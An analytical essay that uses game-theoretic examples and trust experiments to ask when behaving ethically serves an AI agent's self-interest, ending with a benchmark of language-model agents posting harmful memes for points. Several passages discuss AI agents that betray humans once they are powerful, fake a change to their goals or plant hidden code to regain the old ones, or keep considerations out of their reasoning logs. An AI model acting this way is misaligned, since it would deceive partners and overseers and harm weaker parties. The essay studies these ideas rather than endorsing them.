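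They had not yet tested the design, which assumes that agents never break a rule they have agreed to. This leaves out the sensible knave, who would agree to every rule and break one whenever it was safe. They also recognise that the agents might settle on a code people would find unacceptable, like that of the dealers who punish disclosure. They suggest ruling out certain kinds of behaviour in advance, but then people would again be choosing part of the ethics for the agents.

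### Whose interests count

Cooperation may explain a large part of human morality. Kuipers cites research by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping family, returning favours and respecting property. The descriptions almost always mentioned these behaviours and always treated them as good. The philosopher Allen Buchanan agrees that morality began with cooperation but argues that there is more to it than cooperation.

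Care for people who can no longer contribute is hard to explain by self-interest. Kuipers suggests it works like insurance. Hunters take more risks for the group if they trust it to look after them when they are injured. A self-interested hunter has a reason to support the custom because he or she may need it one day. A software agent that will never be old or injured has no such reason, unless other agents would think less of it for refusing to help.

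The same limit applies to anyone whose response can't affect the agent. Suppose the seller replaces the laptop's battery and has the old one dumped in a stream. If the people downstream never trade with the seller, and the seller's trading partners won't hear about it, the four-step argument gives the seller no reason to pay for safe disposal. The argument also weakens when an agent is so powerful that its partners can't realistically refuse to deal with it.

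Even among peers, the argument gives an agent a reason to be honest but no reason to care about its partners. At δ = 0.8, a seller that cares about its buyers and one that only calculates will both be honest if buyers notice cheating 30% of the time. At 20%, only the calculating seller will cheat. Buyers who don't know how often they would notice cheating would therefore prefer the seller that cares. If they can recognise such sellers, a company has a commercial reason to build one, but that seller will have to be honest even when honesty loses the company money.

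## When does it stop being in an agent's interest to behave ethically?

In the monthly exchange, the seller has a reason to be honest because its partner wants honest goods, can refuse to trade, will recognise the seller next month and expects to meet it again. Any of these conditions can fail, and software agents can avoid some of them more easily than people can.

### An agent that doesn't need its partners

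The argument from self-interest assumes that an agent can achieve more if others cooperate with it. Suppose the seller can get x points a month without its partner, by trading with someone else or doing the partner's work itself. Cheating still gains it 1 point, but losing the partner now means losing only 2 − x points a month. At δ = 0.8, that loss adds up to 4(2 − x) points, so honesty is in the seller's interest only if x is at most 1.75. If x is 2, the seller can fully replace the partner and loses nothing when the partner refuses to trade.

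A powerful agent could also take what it wants. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a superintelligence, an agent that reasons about means and ends far better than any human, would have a reason to gather resources and remove threats with almost any final goal. An agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its goal would stay the same, but "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn", Bostrom writes. If an agent behaves well only because doing so serves its goal, even a long record of good conduct is poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

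Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine three ways greater intelligence might make an agent kinder: the agent might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They consider each insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately provide for it. JoshuaFox (2012), in *Benevolence*, says kindness to humans is useful to an AI system only while the two have roughly equal power, because a much more intelligent system wouldn't care about the rewards and punishments people can deliver.

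People sometimes put this objection as "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) summarizes the reasoning as "Why negotiate when you can steal?" and thinks it is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful jobs, such as clearing crumbs out of machinery, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a wage. The lack of trade may therefore have more to do with communication than with power, and people and AI systems can communicate. Still, even if a weak party has something worth buying, a strong agent will buy it only if taking it is difficult or risky.

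Suppose honest trade with a peer is worth 10 points in total, as it is at δ = 0.8. Seizing everything the peer owns is worth 16 points if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails. A selfish agent does better by trading unless seizure has more than a 62.5% chance of success.

Agents can lower a stronger agent's chance of winning a fight by defending one another. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) points out that there is a big gap between being more powerful than any other agent and being more powerful than all of them combined. Suppose one agent has a strength of 3, nine others have a strength of 1 each, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the fight. The strong agent beats a lone victim 75% of the time, so it attacks. If one ally joins the victim, the strong agent's chance falls to 60% and it prefers to trade. If all nine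 fight together, it would need a strength of more than 15 to make attacking worthwhile.

Coalitions are less dependable than this arithmetic suggests. Each potential ally would rather let others take the risk, and the attacker can offer one of them a share of the goods to stay away. A coalition that succeeds may also become too powerful for anyone else to resist. Beren raises the possibility that AI agents will merge and pursue a joint utility function instead of trading. If nine of ten peers merged, the last would have no potential allies.

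Omohundro (2009) suggests in *Creating a Cooperative Future* that some weak agents could survive without allies by forcing attackers to use a lot of resources. He expects competing AI systems to make their physical structures so complex that rivals waste resources on sensing and predicting them. This "Mutually Assured Distraction" would use up resources on all sides, giving them a reason to make peace. The weaker side benefits because a problem can be much easier to set than to solve, just as a jigsaw is easier to cut up than to put back together. Omohundro assumes here that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

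That assumption is probably true, but it isn't quite enough. It means only that some instances of a problem are hard, and the defender needs an easy way to produce instances that are nearly always hard. A difficult puzzle also doesn't help much if the attacker can cut off the defender's electricity.

Even the strongest agent may not be sure that it is the strongest. Bostrom writes that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates an agent's reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody fully understands. The agent might suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. In the example above, suppose the agent is sure to win unless its victim has a hidden protector. It would then hold back if it put the chance of a protector above 37.5%, but if the prize were 100 points instead of 16, that chance would have to exceed 90%. Fear of unknown rivals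 could also make the agent gather resources faster, at the expense of the weaker agents it already knows about.

### Protection for those who can't refuse

Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them or make them feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing without permission. He says people plainly have this relationship with animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine the same relationship there and to abandon both justice and humanity. The powerful may therefore treat others as defenceless when it suits them, and a purely selfish agent would have no sense of humanity to restrain it.

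Moral theories based on agreement for mutual advantage have the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, people have a reason to include someone in the agreement only if that person can contribute to it or at least threaten to disrupt it. This may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

Lawrence Becker replies that most disabled people already contribute or could do so with suitable help, and that mutual insurance could cover the rest. But healthy people who know their own risks may refuse to pay the same premiums as people who already need care. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on care also contribute by helping to build trust, which makes agreements easier to enforce. But someone who can't contribute even in this way remains outside the agreement.

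Animals can gain protection because a person cares about them. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism can give many animals enough moral standing to require decent treatment. The objection is that this protection depends on what people like Bob happen to care about, and on whether anyone needs their agreement.

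Suppose the laptop seller can dump its old battery in a stream or pay $15 to dispose of it safely, and a partner whose trade is worth $200 cares about the people and animals downstream. If there is a 10% chance that the partner will find out and leave, dumping the battery has an expected cost of $20, so the seller pays for safe disposal. If the partner's trade is worth only $100, the expected cost is $10, so the seller dumps the battery, even though dumping it would do the same harm downstream in both cases.

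People who had nothing to offer powerful AI agents would be like those living downstream. They would need an agent that cared about people and whose cooperation the other agents valued. Designers might build such an agent, but the argument from self-interest gives no reason to expect one otherwise.

### Cheap new names

An agent that needs its partners may still escape punishment by changing its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she moved on to other groups with new stories.

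In their model, the members of a large site meet at random each period and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each payoff is 1 less than in the monthly exchange, so two honest members get 1 each, two cheats get 0 each, and a cheat who meets an honest member gets 2 while the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each period and newcomers replace them.

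Members with permanent names can keep each other honest by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous period. But if new names are free, a cheat can take its 2 points and return as a newcomer. The members could deter this if they all cheated forever after a single offence, but then one mistyped key would end cooperation on the whole site.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to pay dues. Newcomers are honest with established members, who cheat them with probability q. Being cheated costs a newcomer 2 points compared with an honest deal, and 90% of the members it might meet are established, so its first period is worth 1 − 1.8q on average. An established member meets a newcomer 10% of the time and gains an extra point by cheating it, so its average is 1 + 0.1q. The gap is 1.9q. An established member that cheats another one gains 1 point now and, if it is still on the site next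 period, loses that gap by starting again. The dues therefore deter cheating if

0.9 × 1.9q ≥ 1

This requires q to be at least 0.585. At that level, a newcomer's first period is worth about −0.05 points, compared with 1.06 for an established member. Over an average stay of ten periods, each member loses only about half a point out of ten, because it recovers part of its dues from later newcomers.

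Friedman and Resnick prove that, on a large site where members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better than one that transfers value from newcomers to established members. Established members must be better off than newcomers, or people would gain by cheating and then returning under a new name, and this transfer is the least wasteful way to create that difference. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when members can freely change names. On eBay, for example, sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately.

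The cost of dues rises with turnover. If a quarter of the members leave each period, dues use up 14% of the gains from cooperation instead of 5%. If more than about 38% leave, q would have to be greater than 1, so these dues could no longer deter a cheat. Turnover could easily be that high in a marketplace full of agents that owners create for one job and then delete.

An entry fee can replace the dues, but it is hard to find one that suits everyone. Suppose rich members care about a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor members do. A fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating would then be worth at least 111 points to the poor. Poor members expect to gain only 10 points from their whole time on the site, so they won't join.

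Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent name for each site. An intermediary would check that the person had not already received one, then certify the new name without seeing it. They compare the cryptography to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Members would keep their privacy. They could still use other names, but other members would refuse to cooperate with uncertified names.

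### Copies and their shared record

Issuing one certificate per person assumes that persons are easy to count. Software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, and Bostrom suggests that advanced ones might also swap memories and download skills. He compares a population of them to a "functional soup" and thinks that, for some purposes, it may be better to tell them apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. Knowing an agent's goals would help buyers predict its conduct, but they can't see those goals.

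If every copy of an agent gets its own reputation record, an agent with a bad record can be replaced by a copy with a clean one. If all copies of a model share one record, an honest user's agent gets blamed for frauds that other users told the same model to commit. Attaching the record to the agent's owner seems better, because the owner gives the instructions and keeps the profit. An owner could still escape a bad record by registering new companies, so the marketplace would need to know who controls them.

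Even when copies of an agent have the same owner, sharing a record can weaken each copy's incentive to be honest. At $5 a rating point, the 7 points between Silent and Disclose are worth $35 to a laptop seller working alone. If a hundred copies share a record that is a hundred times as long, one bad sale moves the rating about a hundredth as far but affects the prices that all of them get. Together they still lose about $35, but the copy that made the sale loses only about 35 cents. An owner who adds up the profits of all the copies will count the full $35, while a copy told to maximise its own profit will count only its 35 cents.

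### A deal that everyone knows is the last

Suppose the seller and its regular partner know that they will trade for exactly ten months. In month ten there is no later trade to protect, so both do better by cheating. In month nine, both know they will cheat in month ten whatever happens, so honesty can't gain them anything later and they cheat then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to month eight and every earlier month, so two perfectly selfish and rational agents cheat from the start. Each gets 10 points over the ten months instead of 20.

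An uncertain end date can prevent backward induction from ruling out honesty. If there is always an 80% chance of another exchange, the agents trade five times on average, but no month is certain to be the last, so they have no final month to reason back from. Honesty can then be stable if δ is at least 1/2. But an uncertain end date isn't enough if the agents know the latest possible one. If both know that the seller's licence expires after month ten, they can reason back from that month, even if trade will probably stop sooner.

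Software agents may often know when their last deal is coming. An owner might set one up for a single clearance sale, or a company might announce the date it will retire a model. The eBay sellers who received more complaints just before leaving may have faced the same temptation.

Not everyone reasons backwards like this. In the slides for one of his talks, Omohundro mentions a result by the game theorist Robert Aumann that agents with limited reasoning can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. For example, a program that can't count to ten can't wait until month ten to cheat. If its partner plays tit-for-tat, honesty throughout earns it 20 points, only one less than it would get by cheating only in the last month.

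This gives little reassurance about more capable agents, because they can count. Beren similarly argues that people follow moral rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because they can't work out in each case whether stealing would benefit them. An agent with enough computing power might calculate exactly when to cheat, though Beren allows that the answer might be never.

A seller that can sell its name when it leaves may also have something to protect in its last deal. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell their names keeps sellers cooperative until they leave. If a buyer will pay $6 per rating point for the laptop seller's name, the 7 points between Disclose and Silent are worth $42, slightly more than the $40 that disclosure costs. But the buyer may be a cheat who wants to exploit a trusted name. In an earlier model by Tadelis, names pass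 from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones, which makes the names less informative but not worthless.

### When the group rewards bad conduct

Ethical behavior stops being in an agent's interest when its partners don't want it, even if those partnerships last and the agent can't change its name. If dealers stopped trading with anyone who disclosed battery faults, an agent would be safer staying silent. Sellers who trust one another can also use that trust against their customers.

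Suppose two dealers buy refurbished laptops for $250 each and have ten customers a month between them. If both charge $300, each sells five laptops and earns $250. A dealer that drops its price to $299 gets all ten customers and earns $490, but the other then cuts its price to $250 and neither makes a profit again. The dealer that undercuts therefore gains $240 once and loses $250 a month from then on. Keeping prices high is stable if δ is at least 0.49, almost the same threshold as for honesty in the monthly exchange. The dealers are reliable partners to each other, but their customers pay $500 a month more in total than they would if the laptops sold for $250.

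Longer memory, better detection of cheating and a more certain future make honest trade more stable, but they also stabilise cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense. Omohundro's slides give the example of airlines, which compete for customers but run frequent-flier programmes that lock customers in, so they can all raise prices. A new laptop dealer could undercut existing dealers unless they persuaded suppliers not to deal with it.

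The philosophers Carole Pateman and Charles Mills use the idea of a social contract to explain oppression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pateman argues that men had an implicit contract to enforce patriarchy, and Mills argues that white people had one to enforce white supremacy. Members of each group could deal fairly with one another while exploiting those outside the group.

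Defenders of contractarianism reply that contracts that exclude people are irrational, because those people could contribute and benefit like anyone else. That is right when the dominant group gains more from fair trade than from exploitation. But if others can't refuse its demands, the group may gain more by force than by trading. According to Beren, cooperation evolves because groups outcompete individuals. That is likewise a reason for members to cooperate within a group, and their cooperation may leave outsiders worse off.

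An agent that disagrees with its group's norm may lose too much by acting on its own view. Hume considers a virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law, and concludes that the man must look after his own safety because justice is no longer of use to him or anyone else.

### Changing goals to win trust

An agent that can rewrite its goals might be able to give others a reason to trust it even in a one-off deal. Bostrom argues that agents normally have reason to protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. But he makes an exception for an agent that loses good deals because potential partners don't trust it. Such an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify this change.

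Suppose a dealer offers a laptop for $200. It costs the dealer $150 and is worth $300 to the seller, who will pay after delivery. No court will enforce the debt, and the two will never meet again.

1. If the seller pays, it gains $100 and the dealer gains $50. If it doesn't pay, it gains $300 and the dealer loses $150.
2. The dealer expects the seller not to pay and refuses to ship, so both get nothing.
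3. The seller changes its utility function to subtract $250 whenever it breaks a promise, and shows the dealer the change.
4. Paying is now worth $100 to the seller and not paying only $50, so the dealer can safely ship.

The seller ends up $100 better off than without the change, even judged by its original goal. It will still prefer to pay no matter how often it reconsiders after delivery.

However, the seller would do even better by pretending to change, since it would then get the laptop for nothing. If the dealer catches a fake change with probability v and refuses to ship, pretending is worth 300(1 − v) on average. A real change is better only if v is above 2/3. The dealer should ship only if it is at least 75% confident that the change is real.

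Checking the utility function once may not be enough. If the seller has really changed its function, it has no reason to reverse the change, because under the new function a broken promise would still count as a $250 loss. But before making the change, it could have hidden an instruction to restore the old function after delivery. The dealer would need to inspect the whole program and know that the seller would actually run that program.

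Omohundro's slides list revealing source code and changing utility functions among the possible ways to a "rational peace". Beren speculates that AI systems might one day read one another's internal states so well that deception becomes nearly impossible. Today's language models are still too hard to read for that. A bond can make an agent's promise credible without anyone inspecting its goals. If the seller deposits $250 with a third party and forfeits it by not paying, it has the same reason to pay as the rewritten seller. Friedman and Resnick point out that bonds require a central authority to judge who has misbehaved, and that people on the internet often distrust such authorities.

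Being provably honest can also cost an agent money. If buyers know that a seller can't lie, they will take silence about the battery as an admission that it is faulty. A seller with mostly faulty laptops may therefore decline to make itself provably honest, and buyers could infer from this that its laptops are probably faulty. Rewriting one's goals doesn't always serve ethical ends either. A seller could rewrite itself to prefer no deal to one that gave it less than 90% of the gains, and then show the change to the buyer. If both did this, they would never agree on a deal.

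An agent that expects to outgrow its partners could reassure them by changing its goals so that it would keep its promises even after it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. But it has a self-interested reason to do this only while it still needs them, and only if they can verify the change. It also has no such reason to include weaker parties in its promises unless the partners it needs insist on this while they can still refuse to cooperate.

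## Does an agent lose trust by openly weighing ethics against money?

A selling agent that puts a price on honesty will be dishonest when it can gain more than that price. If a rating point is worth $5 and the partner's trade is worth $200, staying silent about the battery costs the laptop seller $95 in future income (7 × $5 for the rating and 0.3 × $200 for the partner). Staying silent earns only $40 more than disclosing the fault, so the seller discloses it. If the profit from staying silent rose from $100 to more than $155, the seller would conceal the fault. A seller that gives honesty strict priority over money would disclose it however large that profit was.

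A partner who learns about the $95 may trust the seller less, even if the seller has always been honest. Suppose the partner stops treating an honest sale as a sign of good character, so its chance of staying after an honest sale falls from 90% to 75%, while its chance of staying after a silent sale remains 60%. Silence now costs the seller only 35 + 0.15 × 200 = $65. The seller would therefore stay silent for $30 less than before, which gives the partner another reason to leave. The seller treated the 90% as fixed, but it depended partly on the partner not knowing about the calculation.

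### What a buyer does with the price

Suppose the same seller offers workstations worth $1,000 in working order and $800 with a certain fault. A quarter of them have the fault, and buyers can't detect it before paying. Hiding it gains the seller $200, so a seller whose price is $95 will hide it. A buyer who knows that price will ignore the lack of a warning and pay only the average value, $950. Hiding the fault then gains $150, which is still more than $95, so the seller hides it anyway.

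A seller that buyers know to be honest at any price gets $1,000 for a good workstation and $800 for a faulty one, which also averages $950. But if buyers complain as much as before, the calculating seller loses $95 in future income each time it hides a fault, or an average of about $24 per workstation. It would make more money if it were honest at any price and buyers knew it.

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank used this kind of problem to explain emotions such as guilt. People who would feel terrible about cheating a business partner pass up some profitable chances to cheat. But if others can recognise that they feel this way, they will be offered jobs and partnerships in which cheating would be easy to hide, and these offers may be worth more than the missed chances. Someone who is honest only because it is profitable can't win this trust while being open about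 that motive, because partners would expect that person to cheat once honesty stopped being profitable. Gauthier's argument also relies on dispositions that others can see, but Frank's honest people don't acquire theirs by reasoning about their interests.

The argument requires honest emotions to be hard to fake. Frank pointed to signs that people can't fully control, such as facial expressions. He still expected some cheats to survive by imitating honest people, because few people bother to check for cheats when they are rare. The workstation seller could also gain by imitation. If buyers mistake it for a committed seller, it gets $1,000 for every machine and makes about $26 more per machine than a seller that is committed, even after subtracting the future income it loses. A program doesn't show the involuntary signs that Frank described, so buyers need other evidence that it is committed.

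### Cooperating without looking at the cost

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) turn the idea into a game in *Cooperate without looking*. In each round, the first player receives an envelope stating the size of the temptation to cheat, and can open it before deciding whether to cheat. The second player sees whether the first player looked and whether it cheated, then decides whether to continue.

Suppose the seller earns 2 points from an honest round. Cheating earns it 3 points in nine rounds out of ten and 20 in the tenth. The partner gains 2 points when the seller is honest and loses 20 when it cheats. If the partner continues, there is an 80% chance of another round. If it leaves, neither earns anything more.

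1. Permanent honesty is worth 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points to the seller.
2. A seller that looks will cheat when it sees the 20. If the partner left only after being cheated, the seller would average about 13.6 points over the whole relationship.
3. The partner would lose 0.2 points per round on average, because 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. It therefore does better to leave as soon as the seller looks.
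4. Once looking ends the relationship, a seller that looks may as well cheat immediately, which earns 4.7 points on average. Leaving the envelope closed earns 10.

In general, let a be the payoff from an honest round, w the chance of another round, and p the chance that the temptation is low. Cheating pays cₗ when the temptation is low and cₕ when it is high. Cooperation without looking is stable when

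a / (1 − w) ≥ pcₗ + (1 − p)cₕ

If the seller looks, cooperation is stable only when a / (1 − w) is at least cₕ. Not looking therefore matters when the future is worth more than the average temptation but less than the largest one. Permanent cheating is also stable in this game, as it was in the monthly exchange.

The partner must be able to tell whether the seller looked at the prices. Hoffman and colleagues mention slower reactions, larger pupils and a faster heartbeat as signs that a person is deliberating. A program can compare two prices in a millisecond, so a fast answer is weak evidence that it didn't compare them. A designer could keep the sale price from the part of the program that writes fault warnings, and let partners verify the separation. However, the designer may have looked at the prices in advance, or may give that part access to the price before an unusually large sale.

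### Taboo trade-offs

People may object to an agent weighing ethics against money, even when this leads to the right choice. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important. A taboo trade-off weighs such a value against money. Tetlock and colleagues argue that someone who puts a cash value on a friendship is no longer fit to be a friend: "To compare is to destroy." They call this "constitutive incommensurability". Options are incommensurable in the ordinary sense when they can't be ranked, but here the person may easily rank the friendship and the money.

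The first experiment involved 127 students from political groups on American campuses. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body parts and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians hardly objected to either kind of purchase.

The second experiment had 228 participants, who read about a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. In another, he had one liver and two dying boys, which Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic trade-off because both sides involve a sacred value. The director decided either quickly and easily, or with difficulty after long thought. Participants' average outrage was as follows:

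| Director's decision | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the boy instead of keeping the $1 million | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the $1 million for other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chooses between the two boys | 4.37 | 3.18 |

When the director saved the boy, participants were more than twice as outraged if he had thought about the money for a long time. Their willingness to dismiss him, punish him or end a friendship with him also rose, from 1.66 to 3.13. When he had to choose between the boys, people judged him less harshly if he had thought for a long time.

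A warning about a laptop battery is much less serious than a child's life, so buyers would probably react less strongly. The libertarians' answers also suggest that whether a trade-off is taboo depends on the community. Peer machines would share the taboo only if their designers or training gave it to them. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that even people who hold a value sacred often accept a taboo trade-off when somebody describes it as routine or tragic. A dishonest seller could exploit this by describing a missing fault warning as a way to keep listings short.

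### Whom people trust with their money

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested whether a person's moral judgments affect how much others trust them with money. They used a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Before playing, participants learned whether the recipient would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others.

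In the version with real payments, 144 participants sent an average of 59% of their money to someone who refused to push the man, compared with 40% to someone who would push him. Participants who would themselves have pushed the man showed no clear preference. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, a page in an atlas of replications, records a successful replication from 2017.

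People didn't always trust the strict rule-follower more, however. When diverting the trolley would send it onto a track with one worker, participants trusted recipients who would divert it and recipients who wouldn't about equally. In another study, 145 participants considered a trapped soldier who begged his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. They sent 64% of their money to someone who would kill the soldier to spare him the torture, and 51% to someone who said killing is always wrong. Everett and colleagues conclude that people look for partners who respect others' wishes and won't use people as mere means. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, likewise found that the preference depends on the dilemma.

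These dilemmas weigh lives against lives, not honesty against profit, because nobody in them profits from the sacrifice. The judgments may also be a poor guide to conduct. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* used a dilemma in which a switch drops the man onto the tracks. Participants sent 69.2% of their money to people who refused to drop him and 57.7% to people who would drop him, according to figures in *Correction* (2019) by Capraro, Sippel and colleagues. Yet those who refused were no more trustworthy in the trust game. A selling agent could also give the trusted answer to a trolley question regardless of how it handles faulty batteries.

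Whether someone checks what cooperating would cost them seems to be better evidence of their trustworthiness. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on this. In the first, people could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. The second measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

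The difference in conduct between people who check the cost of helping and those who don't may be small. In a replication, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, helpers who didn't check the cost returned 48.74% of the money in a trust game, compared with 43.54% for those who did. People who punished others without checking the cost did not signal trustworthiness by doing so. A seller that refuses to deal with a suspected cheat may therefore gain nothing by ignoring the cost of refusing.

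These experiments come closer to the seller's situation because the decision-maker pays the cost. But people who choose not to look may already differ in character from those who look. Stopping an ordinary selling agent from reading prices doesn't give it that character, although it could still keep the agent honest.

### When people judge a machine

People seem to trust machines less than humans from the start, but machines may lose less trust by calculating. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first two, participants read a dilemma, then saw advice from either a human expert or an AI system. They trusted the AI system less even when it gave the same advice for the same reason.

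Participants also tended to distrust advisers who recommended killing one person to save several, even after the researchers adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice. In the second study, this penalty was larger for human advisers than for AI systems, perhaps because participants expected a machine to add up lives. In the last study, 48.5% picked the adviser who always endorsed the sacrifice as the one most likely to be an AI system. Participants most trusted the adviser who always rejected the sacrifice, above one who changed its answer when the number of people who could be saved rose from five to a thousand.

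A selling agent might similarly lose less trust than a human seller by revealing how it weighs ethics against money, because buyers already suspect that it makes such trade-offs. But the advisers in these studies had nothing to gain from their advice, and participants rated their trustworthiness without risking any money on them.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, used a trust game with a representative sample of 400 Americans. Participants trusted AI recipients less than human ones, especially when the recipients seemed cold. The experiment varied warmth and competence, not whether the recipient calculated, so the finding about coldness would apply to an agent that openly weighs ethics against money only if people took the weighing as a sign of coldness.

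Poor advice doesn't fully explain the distrust. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people to compare answers to ethical questions from GPT-4, now an old model, with those of a *New York Times* ethics columnist. Participants rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's answers when they had to choose. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, some participants doubted a robot adviser's morals even when they agreed with its advice. One complained, "He only sees the end goal."

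Some results favour machines that weigh consequences. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which a chatbot recommended actions in various dilemmas. When the stakes were high, people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one, particularly if it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more. People generally found the warm chatbot more trustworthy when the stakes were low, as they are in most laptop sales.

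People make the judgments in all of these studies. The results are therefore evidence about a selling agent's human customers, and about a machine partner whose owner can tell it to stop trading. They provide little evidence about how one machine would judge another if no person intervened.

### The case for showing the weights

In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Molly Crockett explains why people judge character from decisions. She says of a stranger, "I don't know what your utility function looks like." But a machine that could read the laptop seller's program could work out that the seller discloses any fault if hiding it gains less than $95. If hiding a fault would gain the seller $40, the machine could rely on disclosure as safely as if the seller refused on principle to hide faults.

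Knowing the seller's price for honesty also lets a buyer protect itself on larger deals. For the workstation, where hiding the fault gains the seller $200, the buyer could require a $110 deposit that the seller forfeits if it has hidden a fault. If hidden faults are always discovered, hiding one costs the seller $205, so it discloses the fault and can sell good workstations for the full $1,000. The owner can also correct the weights, for example by raising the value of a rating point from $5 to $15, which raises the seller's price for honesty from $95 to $165. If a seller only promises never to lie, its owner may not learn that it would lie for enough money until somebody offers that much.

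Rigid rules also fail in rare cases. Suppose the seller has promised to ship the laptop on Friday, but on Thursday the battery starts to swell and could catch fire in the post. An agent that never breaks a promise would ship it anyway. A more flexible agent would delay, but the buyer may wonder whether the swollen battery is an excuse.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, model this choice between rules. Agents first decide whether to contribute to a shared project, and others then decide whether to trust them. In one of the paper's examples, contributing normally costs 0.5 points, a contribution gives the others 0.75, and the next partner's trust is worth 2. Under a rigid rule, anyone who fails to contribute loses that trust, so contributing pays for agents with a discount factor of at least 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Under a flexible rule, the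 others forgive anyone who seems to have had a good excuse. If a shirker can pass off a false excuse with probability ε, contributing pays only when

δ ≥ 0.5 / (2(1 − ε))

At ε = 0.4 the threshold is about 0.42, so agents with discount factors between 0.25 and 0.42 contribute under the rigid rule but shirk under the flexible one. However, the rigid rule wastes effort in real hardship. Very patient agents contribute then to keep their reputations, even though a contribution takes 2 points from them and still gives the others only 0.75.

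If others can check every excuse, ε is 0 and the flexible rule deters shirking as well as the rigid one, without the waste. Lie-Panis and colleagues are explaining human morality, but by the same reasoning, machines might be able to rely less on rigid rules if they could check one another's records. The laptop buyer could accept the delay after seeing the battery's sensor readings, as long as the seller couldn't alter them.

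A partner might be able to read a log of a language-model agent's reasoning, but today it can't reliably tell from the model itself what the agent will do. The log may also leave out the consideration that decided the matter. If partners leave whenever a log shows the agent weighing honesty against money, a seller that cares about their trade has a reason to keep the weighing out of its log. The seller has less reason to hide it if partners stay when the sum it would take to make the seller cheat is well above what cheating would earn, and ask for a deposit when it isn't.

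## How do language-model agents trade honesty and harm against money?

The laptop seller's $95 price for honesty comes from weights its designer wrote down. A language-model agent usually has no such list, so researchers have to infer from its choices how much money would make it deceive or harm someone. In experiments without a reputation system, no partner remembers what the agent did, so only its own values and any fixed penalties deter it from doing so.

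### Harmful posts under the threat of elimination

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) puts ten models in a simulated market for internet memes. In each round, an agent reads a news article and an online discussion about a real event, picks one of several memes about it, and chooses a Reddit community to post it in. Popular posts earn "karma", Reddit's points for upvotes, which the agent needs to stay in the market.

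Some of the memes are harmful, meaning they use slurs or dehumanising language against a protected group, get their humour mainly from mocking disability, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, present an invented claim about a public figure as fact, or call for harm in the form of a joke. GPT-5 labelled the memes. Three people checked 600 of them, and agreement on the harmful category was 94.3%. The agents didn't see the labels, but were warned in their instructions that edgy or offensive memes had a 30% chance of removal, with a karma penalty.

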